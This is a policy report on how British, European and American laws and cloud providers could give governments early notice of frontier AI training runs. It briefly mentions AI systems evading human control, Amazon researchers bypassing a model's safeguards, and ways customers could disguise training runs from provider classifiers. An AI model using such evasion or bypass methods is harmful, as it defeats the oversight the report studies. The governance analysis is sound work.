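Members of Parliament have asked how they would find out about such directions. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records a complaint from Ben Spencer, a Conservative. He had asked the minister to confirm that some part of Parliament could scrutinise even the directions the government had redacted, and the minister had answered "Yes." But a letter nine days later, which Spencer called "slightly different", described giving copies to Parliament as the government's default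 position. A default allows exceptions, so outsiders may never learn whether a minister has used the power on a data centre that trains AI.

### The Bill is not yet law

On 5 December 2026 the Bill was still in Parliament. The UK Parliament page *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025. It completed its Commons stages on 16 June 2026. The Lords gave it a second reading on 14 July and debated it in committee on two days in early September. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reports that the Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

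Even if the two houses agree that day, operators will not have to notify Ofcom in January, because data centre duties begin only when ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation. ADS Group, a trade association for aerospace and defence companies, expects a phased start after a government consultation (*Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*). MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government plans to consult on technical thresholds. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, doesn't expect the main duties until around 2028. No official timetable confirms that date, but it is plausible given the number of rules ministers still have to write.

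If that forecast proves right, developers could train several more generations of models in Britain before Ofcom has a complete list of the data centres. The government's attitude to AI in the Bill has changed considerably. When members proposed AI-specific reporting duties at committee stage, the minister asked them to withdraw the amendments. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records him calling the Bill "technology-agnostic" and saying that the government dealt with AI risks mainly at the point of use.

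By October, ministers were considering the measures that the earlier amendments had asked for. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Bill's regime. The government also wanted to better protect essential services against AI systems that evade human control.

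The government then tabled a new clause. In an opinion piece opposing it, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers. In that form, the clause would let officials question the developer directly about training. But it would reach developers through models already in use, so a new developer, or one with no British customers, could finish its first large training run before the clause applied to it.

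Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a more drastic amendment. It called for regulations that would let the Secretary of State order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators of data centres "used for the training, deployment or operation of AI systems" would have had to install shutdown equipment, set up secure communication with the government and hold regular exercises. To enforce these requirements, officials would have needed to know which data centres trained AI models, so the amendment would have led to a register of AI sites, although its sponsors were concerned with emergencies.

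Some peers think even the expanded Bill does too little. Martin (2026), in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that the Lords' National Resilience Committee wanted wider regulation and enough resources for regulators to enforce it.

### Four European laws

The EU's rules are already in force, with the information divided among several laws. NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers cyber security. Its companion, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers physical threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 introduced reporting by data centres. National governments have to write all three directives into their own law, whereas the AI Act applies directly.

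| Law | Who reports to whom | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The developer, to the Commission | Evidence that a model meets or will meet the 10^25 threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that the model will |
| NIS2, registration | Data centre and cloud companies, to national authorities, which pass most of it to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency | Name, type of company, addresses, contact details, countries served, ranges of internet addresses | On registration; changes within two weeks or three months, depending on the list |
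| NIS2, incidents | The same companies, to a national authority or incident response team | Suspected cause, severity, impact and countermeasures | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | National governments identify the companies | For data centres, little beyond the identification | First identification due by 17 July 2026 |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Owners and operators from 500 kW, to a European database, in some countries through a national one | Location, operator, IT power, electricity, water, heat, server capacity, data traffic | By 15 May, for the previous calendar year |

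Only the first row concerns training. The others could still help officials check a developer's notice or detect that a developer failed to send a required one, but some would help much more than others.

### NIS2 registers companies, not buildings

The NIS2 register would help an official contact a data centre company quickly after a cyber attack, but it is much less useful for finding a training site. A company with twelve data centres can appear as a single entry with the address of its main establishment. The required fields don't include a list of its sites, or the power and equipment at each one.

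NIS2 generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff or with more than €10 million in turnover and assets, regardless of their data centres' power capacity. Any company that owns a data centre full of accelerators would easily meet the financial threshold, but the register wouldn't distinguish it from a modest web hosting business.

The largest gap concerns developers that own their clusters. Under Recital 35 of NIS2, "data centre service" should not include data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer with a private cluster in France might have duties under NIS2 because of another service it sells, but not because of the cluster. The British Bill would clearly improve on this.

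NIS2's incident reports have the same limit as those in Britain and Australia. A Commission regulation from October 2024 requires data centre providers to report events such as a complete outage, more than an hour of limited availability, or an intruder gaining access to the site.

The lists may also be incomplete. Member states were supposed to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 for not notifying it that they had fully done so. In a country without such a law, companies had no clear duty to register and no authority to register with.

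The Critical Entities Resilience Directive adds little to what NIS2 already requires of data centre companies. It requires governments to identify companies whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services in eleven sectors, including digital infrastructure. However, Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure companies from the directive's main duties, including risk assessments, resilience plans and incident reports, because NIS2 already covers their digital and physical security. If a government identifies a data centre company as critical, the company comes under the stricter version of NIS2 whatever its size. The decision depends on who would suffer if the service stopped, so governments are unlikely to identify a company as critical because of a training site without outside customers.

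### The energy database has the best figures on capacity

Energy officials ask for far more than security officials do. Under a European Commission regulation of March 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report each site's location, owner, operator and type (enterprise, colocation or co-hosting). They must also report its installed IT power, floor area, total electricity use and the share used by IT equipment. Other required figures cover water, waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic in and out.

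A private training cluster has to report, because the scheme includes enterprise data centres. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The 500 kW threshold is low enough for AI training, since a run of 10^25 operations would take about eight months on half a megawatt of Colossus 2's equipment.

Together, the power and electricity figures show how busy a site was. If the IT equipment in a 100 MW data centre used 700 GWh in a year, it drew 80 MW on average, so officials could rule out the possibility that half the halls were empty.

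But regulators can't use the report to distinguish a training run from other work. A run of 10^26 operations on 100 MW of Colossus 2's equipment would use at most about 30 GWh, or around 4% of that annual total, so ordinary changes in customer demand could easily hide it. Data traffic isn't a clear sign of training either. A training cluster can work for weeks without sending much data to the outside world, but a cluster that answers users' questions in text also sends little data for the electricity it uses.

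Server capacity is less useful to an AI regulator than it sounds. It comes from a standard efficiency test for general-purpose servers, which measures the performance of their processors, memory and storage, but not how fast a GPU can train a model. A hall of accelerators could therefore have a modest reported server capacity while using an enormous amount of electricity. A colocation operator would also need its customers' help to report the figure, because the customers own the servers.

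The reports come too late to give regulators early notice of a training run. A developer that trained a model in January 2026 would contribute to a report due on 15 May 2027, sixteen months later. By then the developer could have released the model and replaced it.

Compliance has also been poor. The Commission estimates that only about a third of eligible data centres reported in the first round, in 2024. Epoch AI, an outside group working from satellite images, estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The two percentages measure different things, but a compulsory scheme ought to do better than outsiders can.

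Reporting started slowly for good reasons. The Commission published the detailed rules in May 2024, and the first reports were due by 15 September. National governments had until October 2025 to write most of the directive into law, so operators that missed the first deadline often had little reason to fear a penalty. Later rounds should go better, but the experience suggests that a government can't assume a site doesn't exist because it is missing from a new database, especially if the owner wants to keep it secret.

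### What operators object to

Operators have worried most about confidentiality. A site's power, electricity use and server capacity can show competitors how full it is and how efficiently it runs. Details of its location and protective systems could also help a saboteur. The Commission accepted the commercial argument, and its 2024 regulation requires it and national governments to keep individual sites' figures confidential. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

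Confidentiality protects operators, but it prevents outside researchers from comparing the reports with satellite images to identify missing sites. Officials would have to do that work themselves, and the energy officials who hold the figures have no particular reason to look for training runs. A middle course would be to publish each large site's name, operator and approximate power, most of which outsiders can often find anyway, and keep the detailed figures private. The directive itself requires operators to make their information public except where laws on business secrets and confidentiality protect it.

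The British Bill would exempt data centres run by the intelligence agencies, and commercial services to the extent that they process the government's secret or top secret material. It would cover other government data centres. Ofcom could therefore remain unaware of training done for an intelligence agency, although the government would presumably know about it through the agency.

The second complaint is that the reporting rules duplicate each other. A company might have to report one cyber attack under NIS2, under data protection law if it exposed personal information, and under other rules if it affected a bank. In November 2025 the Commission responded with a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus. It proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where a company could report an incident once and have the report reach every authority entitled to it. The Critical Entities Resilience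 Directive's exemption for digital infrastructure is also meant to reduce duplication.

In Britain, a company that runs both data centres and a cloud service would face two regulators. The Bill prevents a third overlap by excluding data centre services from its definition of managed services. According to Pinsent Masons, Lord Birt and other peers asked in July whether one central regulator would monitor cyber resilience better than the current set of regulators. A single regulator would help AI oversight because the same officials could link a building to its cloud provider and to that provider's largest customers.

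### Simplification and the next European law

The Digital Omnibus would make incident reporting easier by creating a single entry point, but companies would file the same kinds of report as before, so regulators would learn no more about AI from them. The part of the package that amends the AI Act proposed delaying the rules on high-risk AI systems and giving the Commission's AI Office a larger supervisory role. It did not propose changing the 10^25 threshold or the two-week deadline. In January 2026 the Commission also proposed targeted changes to NIS2, mainly to clarify which companies it covers and reduce the burden on smaller ones.

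The Cloud and AI Development Act might give regulators earlier information about sites. When the Commission announced it in April 2025, it wanted to help at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and suggested simpler permits for projects that met requirements on resource efficiency and innovation. A company applying for a simpler permit would have to describe its project, probably including the planned power, well before construction finished. If applicants also had to disclose their planned accelerators and intended tenants, officials could learn a campus's purpose a year or more before the first chips arrived.

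Like an investment filing, the application would describe the site but not the later training runs. If an AI Act notice or a follow-up question revealed the site used for a run, an official could use the application to check whether the developer had access to enough computing capacity for it. If a 300 MW AI campus opened and no developer submitted a notice, the official would have good reason to question its tenants.

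## What can the US government require companies to report about compute?

Britain and the European Union are building lists of data centres, though these lists reveal little about training. The United States has no such list, although it hosts many of the world's largest AI sites. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report very large training runs up to six months in advance, which would have been a more direct duty than any in British or Australian law. The government dropped that approach in January 2025. Since June 2026 it has intervened far more forcefully in AI companies' business, but only after their models were finished.

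### No register to add data centres to

US policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including information technology. Belonging to a sector doesn't oblige a company to register or to tell the government who owns its assets. The Department of Homeland Security must keep a database of nationally important assets, but it has relied on states to nominate them rather than on owners to report them. In 2006 the department's inspector general found that the database's 77,069 entries included assets of no obvious national importance, such as a petting zoo.

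Congress would have to create a register before the US government could ask companies about megawatts, whereas Australia's government could add that question to its existing register by changing the rules. Congress has created a similar reporting duty for chemicals. Under an anti-terrorism programme, companies that held certain chemicals above set quantities had to report them to Homeland Security, which then decided whether the site needed a security plan. A version for data centres could require companies to report when they hold more than a set number of accelerators. But Congress let the chemical programme's authority expire in July 2023, so even an established reporting duty can lapse if it isn't renewed.

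### Incident reports that companies don't yet have to send

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, is the closest thing to a general reporting duty. It will require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) says these duties will apply to a broad range of owners and operators across the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

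The reporting duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for completing it. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

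Industry objections caused much of the delay. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists complaints that the draft covered too many companies, would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, and was not aligned closely enough with other federal rules. Companies also objected to handing over sensitive information just after an attack.

The draft rule would cover any organisation in a critical sector that exceeds the federal size limit for a small business, and some smaller ones that meet other criteria. It has no separate category for data centres or AI developers, but a large data centre company, cloud provider or frontier developer would probably count as part of the information technology sector and would be well over the size limit. The final rule could exclude some of these companies, because many commenters asked for a narrower scope.

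CISA's decision hardly matters for early notice of training, because companies would report incidents, as in Australia and Britain, and not training that went smoothly.

### The Defense Production Act survey

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, took a more direct route. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that the order directed Commerce to collect information using the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents steer industry towards military needs. The Act also lets the government question companies about the industries that defence depends on, and anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

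The Commerce Department began with a survey in early 2024. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes it as mandatory and says that major AI developers and compute providers had sent their first answers by September. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that also runs export controls, called the survey a pilot.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reporting regular. Under the draft, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an American company would have to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things or planned to within six months:

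1. conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
2. acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, in which a network faster than 300 gigabits per second connects the machines.

The second trigger is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or 43 MW of Colossus 2's equipment. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet either trigger in 2024. The second would cover far more sites today, since even the fifth-largest site in Epoch AI's November ranking had more than 12 times the required capacity.

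Notices were due every quarter, in the middle of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send the company questions, which it had 30 days to answer. They would cover:

- current and planned training of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could perform well at tasks posing serious security risks
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them
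- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous
- other matters bearing on the models' safety, reliability or risk to national security.

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that companies with nothing to report would have to confirm this each quarter. BIS would therefore not have to guess whether a developer that filed nothing between models had stopped training or stopped complying.

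### How well would the rule have worked?

The rule would have covered several cases that infrastructure laws handle badly. A developer that owned its cluster and used it only for its own work would have had to report, whereas Australia's proposed register would probably leave it out. The test for a cluster also depended on a fast network, regardless of whether the buildings shared a fence or a power supply. Because both developers and cluster owners would have had to report, BIS could have compared their answers.

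The draft would not have covered a foreign developer that rented American chips from abroad. The chips' owner would have reported the cluster but would not have had to name its customers. Biden's order dealt with foreign customers of cloud providers separately.

Quarterly notices suited the training runs of 2024 better than those of 2026. If a developer had decided in late July to do a 12-day run in August, it would already have sent its July notice, and its next would have been due about two months after the run ended. A developer that planned the same run in spring would have had to include it in the July notice at the latest, giving BIS a few weeks' warning. Most large runs take months to plan, so the rule would often have given early notice. Requiring developers to update their notices within days of a change of plan would have worked better.

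The first trigger has also become less useful, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. Omaar (2024) had already objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, submitted on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The second trigger would have partly compensated for this, because BIS could have asked a company with a large cluster about all its dual-use models. These included models below 10^26 operations, since the definition of a dual-use model depended on its capabilities. But a developer that rented all its chips could have replied that it didn't possess a cluster.

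### Was this a proper use of a defence production law?

Opponents argued that the Act lets officials find out what industry can supply for national defence, but doesn't cover safety tests on a commercial chatbot. Commerce's earlier surveys had mostly been one-time questionnaires about the health of an industry, whereas the new reporting duty would have had no end date.

The Supreme Court had also just made it riskier to rely on a broad reading of an old law. In *Loper Bright*, decided in June 2024, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Under its "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A critic could argue that oversight of the whole frontier AI industry was such a matter and that Congress had never mentioned it.

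Commerce had a reasonable case for its proposed reporting rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), bureau head Alan Estevez said the rule would build on the agency's long history of surveying defence industries. AI models that can help with cyber attacks or weapons matter to defence. A reporting requirement is also easier to justify than a licensing requirement, because the company remains free to train and sell its model.

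Commerce's questions about clusters, planned runs and the protection of weights would have been the easiest to defend in court, because they resemble the usual survey questions about factories, production plans and security. Its questions about a model's "reliability" were further from the Act's purpose. If a court had struck out only the reliability questions, BIS would have kept nearly every question that helps with early notice.

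No court had the chance to rule on these reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and undo anything that conflicted with his policy. Commerce never issued the final rule, so the quarterly notices never began, and the revocation ended the order's requirement for the survey.

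### What powers remain

Revoking the order didn't change the Defense Production Act. A president could tell Commerce to send a new questionnaire to a dozen companies, perhaps within weeks, if the Act's information-gathering section was in force. The renewal Congress passed in 2018 extended that section only until September 2025, so a new questionnaire would depend on a later extension.

Other powers are narrower. The Commerce Department can demand records to enforce export controls, and CFIUS can question the parties to a foreign investment. Neither has a general power to make an American developer disclose what it is training on American chips.

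Officials can also ask companies for help. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with industry on data centre security. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include information sharing and joint testing. Although it wouldn't have to, an operator worried about spies might well tell these agencies which data halls held valuable model weights.

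### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The Trump administration became more interested in frontier models after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test. Developers can volunteer to:

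- ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition
- give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners
- help choose those partners, who get the model before the general public does.

The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a system lawfully.

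Outsiders know little about how the framework works. The White House finalised it in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. It remained unpublished more than a month later. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article, pointed out that the public couldn't tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

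### Export controls on two finished models

The government soon showed that it could act without companies' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own staff, use either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

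Amazon researchers had caused the alarm by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and getting it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could do the same things. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

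In return, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The letter that lifted the controls reserved Commerce's right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. As Spencer Fane summarises them, none of these commitments requires notice of a training run, though the full terms are secret.

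The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one this broad. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere.

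Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that this contradicts three BIS advisory opinions that remote use of software isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS didn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

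Other companies cooperated with the government despite doubts about the law. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a full launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the framework is now voluntary "in name only". This seems fair for releases, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product in 90 minutes is unlikely to refuse a request to wait.

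In August 2026, a group of senators gave the administration 30 days to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, including restrictions on its development (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### Why none of this shows training in progress

The framework and the export controls both apply only once a model works. The NSA can't test the hacking ability of an untrained model, and it has only the 30 days before release. If a developer finished training a model in August and used it only internally until releasing it the following February, the government might first get access in January.

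The words "under development" in the order allow for earlier notice. A developer could approach the NSA with a partly trained copy of the model halfway through a run, or with a forecast before the run starts. However, the developer would choose when to do this and what to share. The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Export controls could in theory lead a developer to disclose more about its work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that a customer who sends prompts to Fable probably doesn't receive controlled technology, but that someone with access to the weights probably does. Commerce would therefore have a stronger legal case for restricting access by a developer's foreign engineers than it had for restricting access by the public. If Commerce required a licence before those engineers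 could handle an unfinished model's weights, the developer would have to either describe the model in its application or take the engineers off the project.

Commerce would first have to know that the model existed. In June it acted on a report about a model that was already on sale. Through the old survey, it could have learned about a model in advance. Under Biden's order, the government asked companies about their plans but did not restrict what they released. Trump's officials have held up releases without requiring companies to disclose their plans.

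### Bills to register models and data centres

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced two relevant bills in July 2026. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes their terms.

| | Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061) | Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with dangerous capabilities, whatever compute they used | Data centres with power demand of at least 25 MW, whether or not they do AI work |
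| What they provide | An entry in a public register; the weights and software the NSA needs to run the model | Figures on electricity, water, backup power and land use, for publication |
| When | Registration before the model goes on the market; NSA access at least 21 days before | At least 180 days before a new site opens; within 180 days of enactment for existing sites, then every year |
| Penalty | At least $100,000 a day for refusing the NSA access | Up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 for knowing failures |

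The first bill would turn the voluntary framework into a legal duty, with nine fewer days for testing. It wouldn't make release depend on the test results. Its register would list only models about to go on sale, so it would leave out any model that a developer kept for internal use.

The data centre bill would provide more early notice, although it is about utility bills and tax breaks. It would create the first compulsory public list of large data centres in the United States, apparently including those that developers own and use themselves. It would give six months' warning of a new site, which is earlier than any notice the British Bill would provide. If the 25 MW threshold includes cooling, a site at the threshold with the same type of equipment as Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about two to two and a half months, so the list would include most sites that matter for frontier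 training.

Officials would still not learn who was using the computers. The bill would cancel confidentiality clauses that prevent a company from making the required disclosures, but those disclosures don't include the tenant's name. Officials could learn a little more from a separate tax provision, which would deny a tax break to many "AI data centers", defined as sites with at least one graphics processing unit where at least 20% of the facility is used to develop or operate AI. An owner claiming the tax break would have to work out what share of its site was used for AI. But the definition doesn't distinguish training a model from answering customers' questions, and tax officials can't freely share what they learn with security agencies.

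Neither bill is likely to pass soon. King & Spalding thought in July that too little of the session remained to pass them, and bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 lapse with the current Congress, though Warner or somebody else could reintroduce them. Conner mentions two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to set rules for restricting models. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a 2025 bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations before some AI systems go into use, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. Warner's model register would be much more useful for early notice if a simple amendment required developers to register when they reserved the chips for a large run rather than when they were ready to sell.

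### What the state laws reveal

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company can come under the law the day a run starts without having to tell the state about the run. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a frontier model, a report on it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal an unreleased model, but probably only after training. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large frontier developers. Registration will identify the companies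 but not their runs. Both laws require reports of serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may well learn of the next training run, but a developer could start and finish many runs between audits.

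## Can a data centre operator or cloud provider see what its customers train?

The company that owns the accelerators usually knows much more about a training run than any government register contains. A cloud provider that rents 20,000 chips to one customer for two months has to record who the customer is, which machines it has and for how long, in order to bill it. The provider may also be able to work out that the customer is training a model. But none of the British, European or Australian infrastructure laws requires it to report this information routinely to a government.

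### Four ways to get the chips

How much a supplier knows depends on what it supplies.

| Arrangement | Who knows the customer's identity? | Who knows the chips and hours? | Who knows the kind of work? | Which infrastructure laws reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | The developer | The developer | The developer | EU energy reporting; the British Bill from 10 MW; probably not Australia's proposed register |
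| Colocation | The building's operator knows its tenant, but perhaps not the tenant's customers | The tenant exactly; the operator roughly, from power use | The tenant or its customer | EU energy reporting and NIS2; the British Bill and Australia's proposal from 1 MW |
| Rented dedicated machines | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The customer; the provider can often infer it | NIS2 and the British Bill, through the provider; perhaps Australia's proposal |
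| Cloud capacity through a reseller | The reseller; the provider may know only the reseller | The provider and the reseller | The customer; the provider may be able to infer it | The same laws for the provider; the reseller only if it counts as a cloud provider itself |

A colocation operator typically charges for space and power, so it knows how much power each tenant has reserved and used. If a tenant that has reserved 20 MW draws a steady 19 MW for two weeks, the operator can tell that the machines are busy. But the tenant owns the computers and usually the cables between them, so the operator can't measure how the computers work together, and it may not have an exact count of the chips.

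With dedicated machines, the provider owns the computers and reserves them for one customer. Sometimes it keeps its own management software on them, which can record how busy each chip is. On a "bare metal" machine, the customer controls all the software, so the provider can't record chip activity this way, but it still runs the network and can measure how much power the machine uses.

When a customer rents computing power through a reseller, the provider knows which machines are in use and the reseller knows who is using them. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, describes a similar chain in the Malaysian state of Johor. The New York Times had reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. A landlord in that position could accurately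 report its tenant's name, address and power use to a regulator without mentioning the company that was using the chips.

### Estimating compute from the bill

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined how much a provider could find out without reading its customers' code or data. They studied providers' privacy policies and held six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already hold most of the useful records:

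- customer details, such as names, payment details and internet addresses, which a customer can fake
- billing records of the hardware requested and the hours used, which a customer can hardly alter at all
- power use and network traffic between machines, which providers monitor to keep the service running
- how busy each chip's cores and memory are, which some providers collect.

Providers don't normally inspect the code, the training data or the settings of a run.

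A provider can use the billing records to estimate how much computation a customer could have done, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the reservation could supply at most about 2 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, the figure falls to 8 × 10^25. The provider can therefore infer that the customer probably didn't complete a run of 10^26 operations on these machines, but could easily have passed the European threshold of 10^25.

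That figure is an upper limit for any single run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs. A provider can improve the estimate by replacing the assumed 40% with measurements. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and traffic between machines shows which ones worked on the same job. Power use is a rougher guide, since it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Billing records don't show whether the customer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which can change the answer by a factor of two.

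### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means trying to identify what kind of job a customer is running. The simplest version uses only information about the hardware. In 2024, a customer that asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a very fast network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run.

The provider can get a more precise answer from how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expected frontier pre-training to keep the chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The machines would exchange data in regular patterns as they shared their results with each other, and would send little to the outside world. When a model serves the public, its workload and outside traffic rise and fall with demand.

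Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could turn this into a routine:

1. List the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model.
2. Run or simulate known jobs on them, and record the power, traffic and chip activity of each.
3. Use the recordings to set thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types.
4. Ask each customer with such hardware what it intends to do, check the answer against the classifier and investigate if they disagree.

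The method assumes that different kinds of work leave recognisably different traces, and that the provider is willing to look for them. Some evidence supports the first assumption. A team using records from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT trained classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing between ten types of AI model. But that is a different task from distinguishing training from serving users. Researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were probably more uniform than those of paying customers.

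Even a classifier that is 95% accurate might not be good enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are frontier training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the frontier runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 other jobs, so more than four in five reports to the regulator would be false alarms. Filtering by size first would help a lot, because few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run. The customer's own declaration would help too.

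Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Many of the chips are producing answers, as they would when serving customers. Activity may be uneven, and a model learning to use the internet may exchange a lot of data with systems outside the data centre. A provider could look for updated weights moving from the chips that adjust the model to the chips that produce the answers. But Heim and colleagues rated classification as likely to be feasible only for large-scale pre-training and for inference (running a finished model). The MIT classifiers date from 2022, before developers spent much compute on reinforcement learning, so their 95% figure doesn't indicate how often a provider would misclassify this stage.

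A customer can also disguise a run, for example by using unusual number formats, sending fake traffic or deliberately leaving chips idle. Heim and colleagues reply that disguise wastes computing time, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. This argument weakens as algorithms improve, because a developer that needs a tenth of the compute can afford to waste more. Even without disguise, classifiers would need regular updates because new chips and training methods leave different traces.

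The larger problem for early notice is that a classifier has no data to analyse until the job starts. It might flag a 12-day run on the first or second day, and a regulator would then need time to respond. The reservation and the customer's declaration exist before the run, so a government that wants early notice should ask for those first and use classification to check them.

### Know your customer

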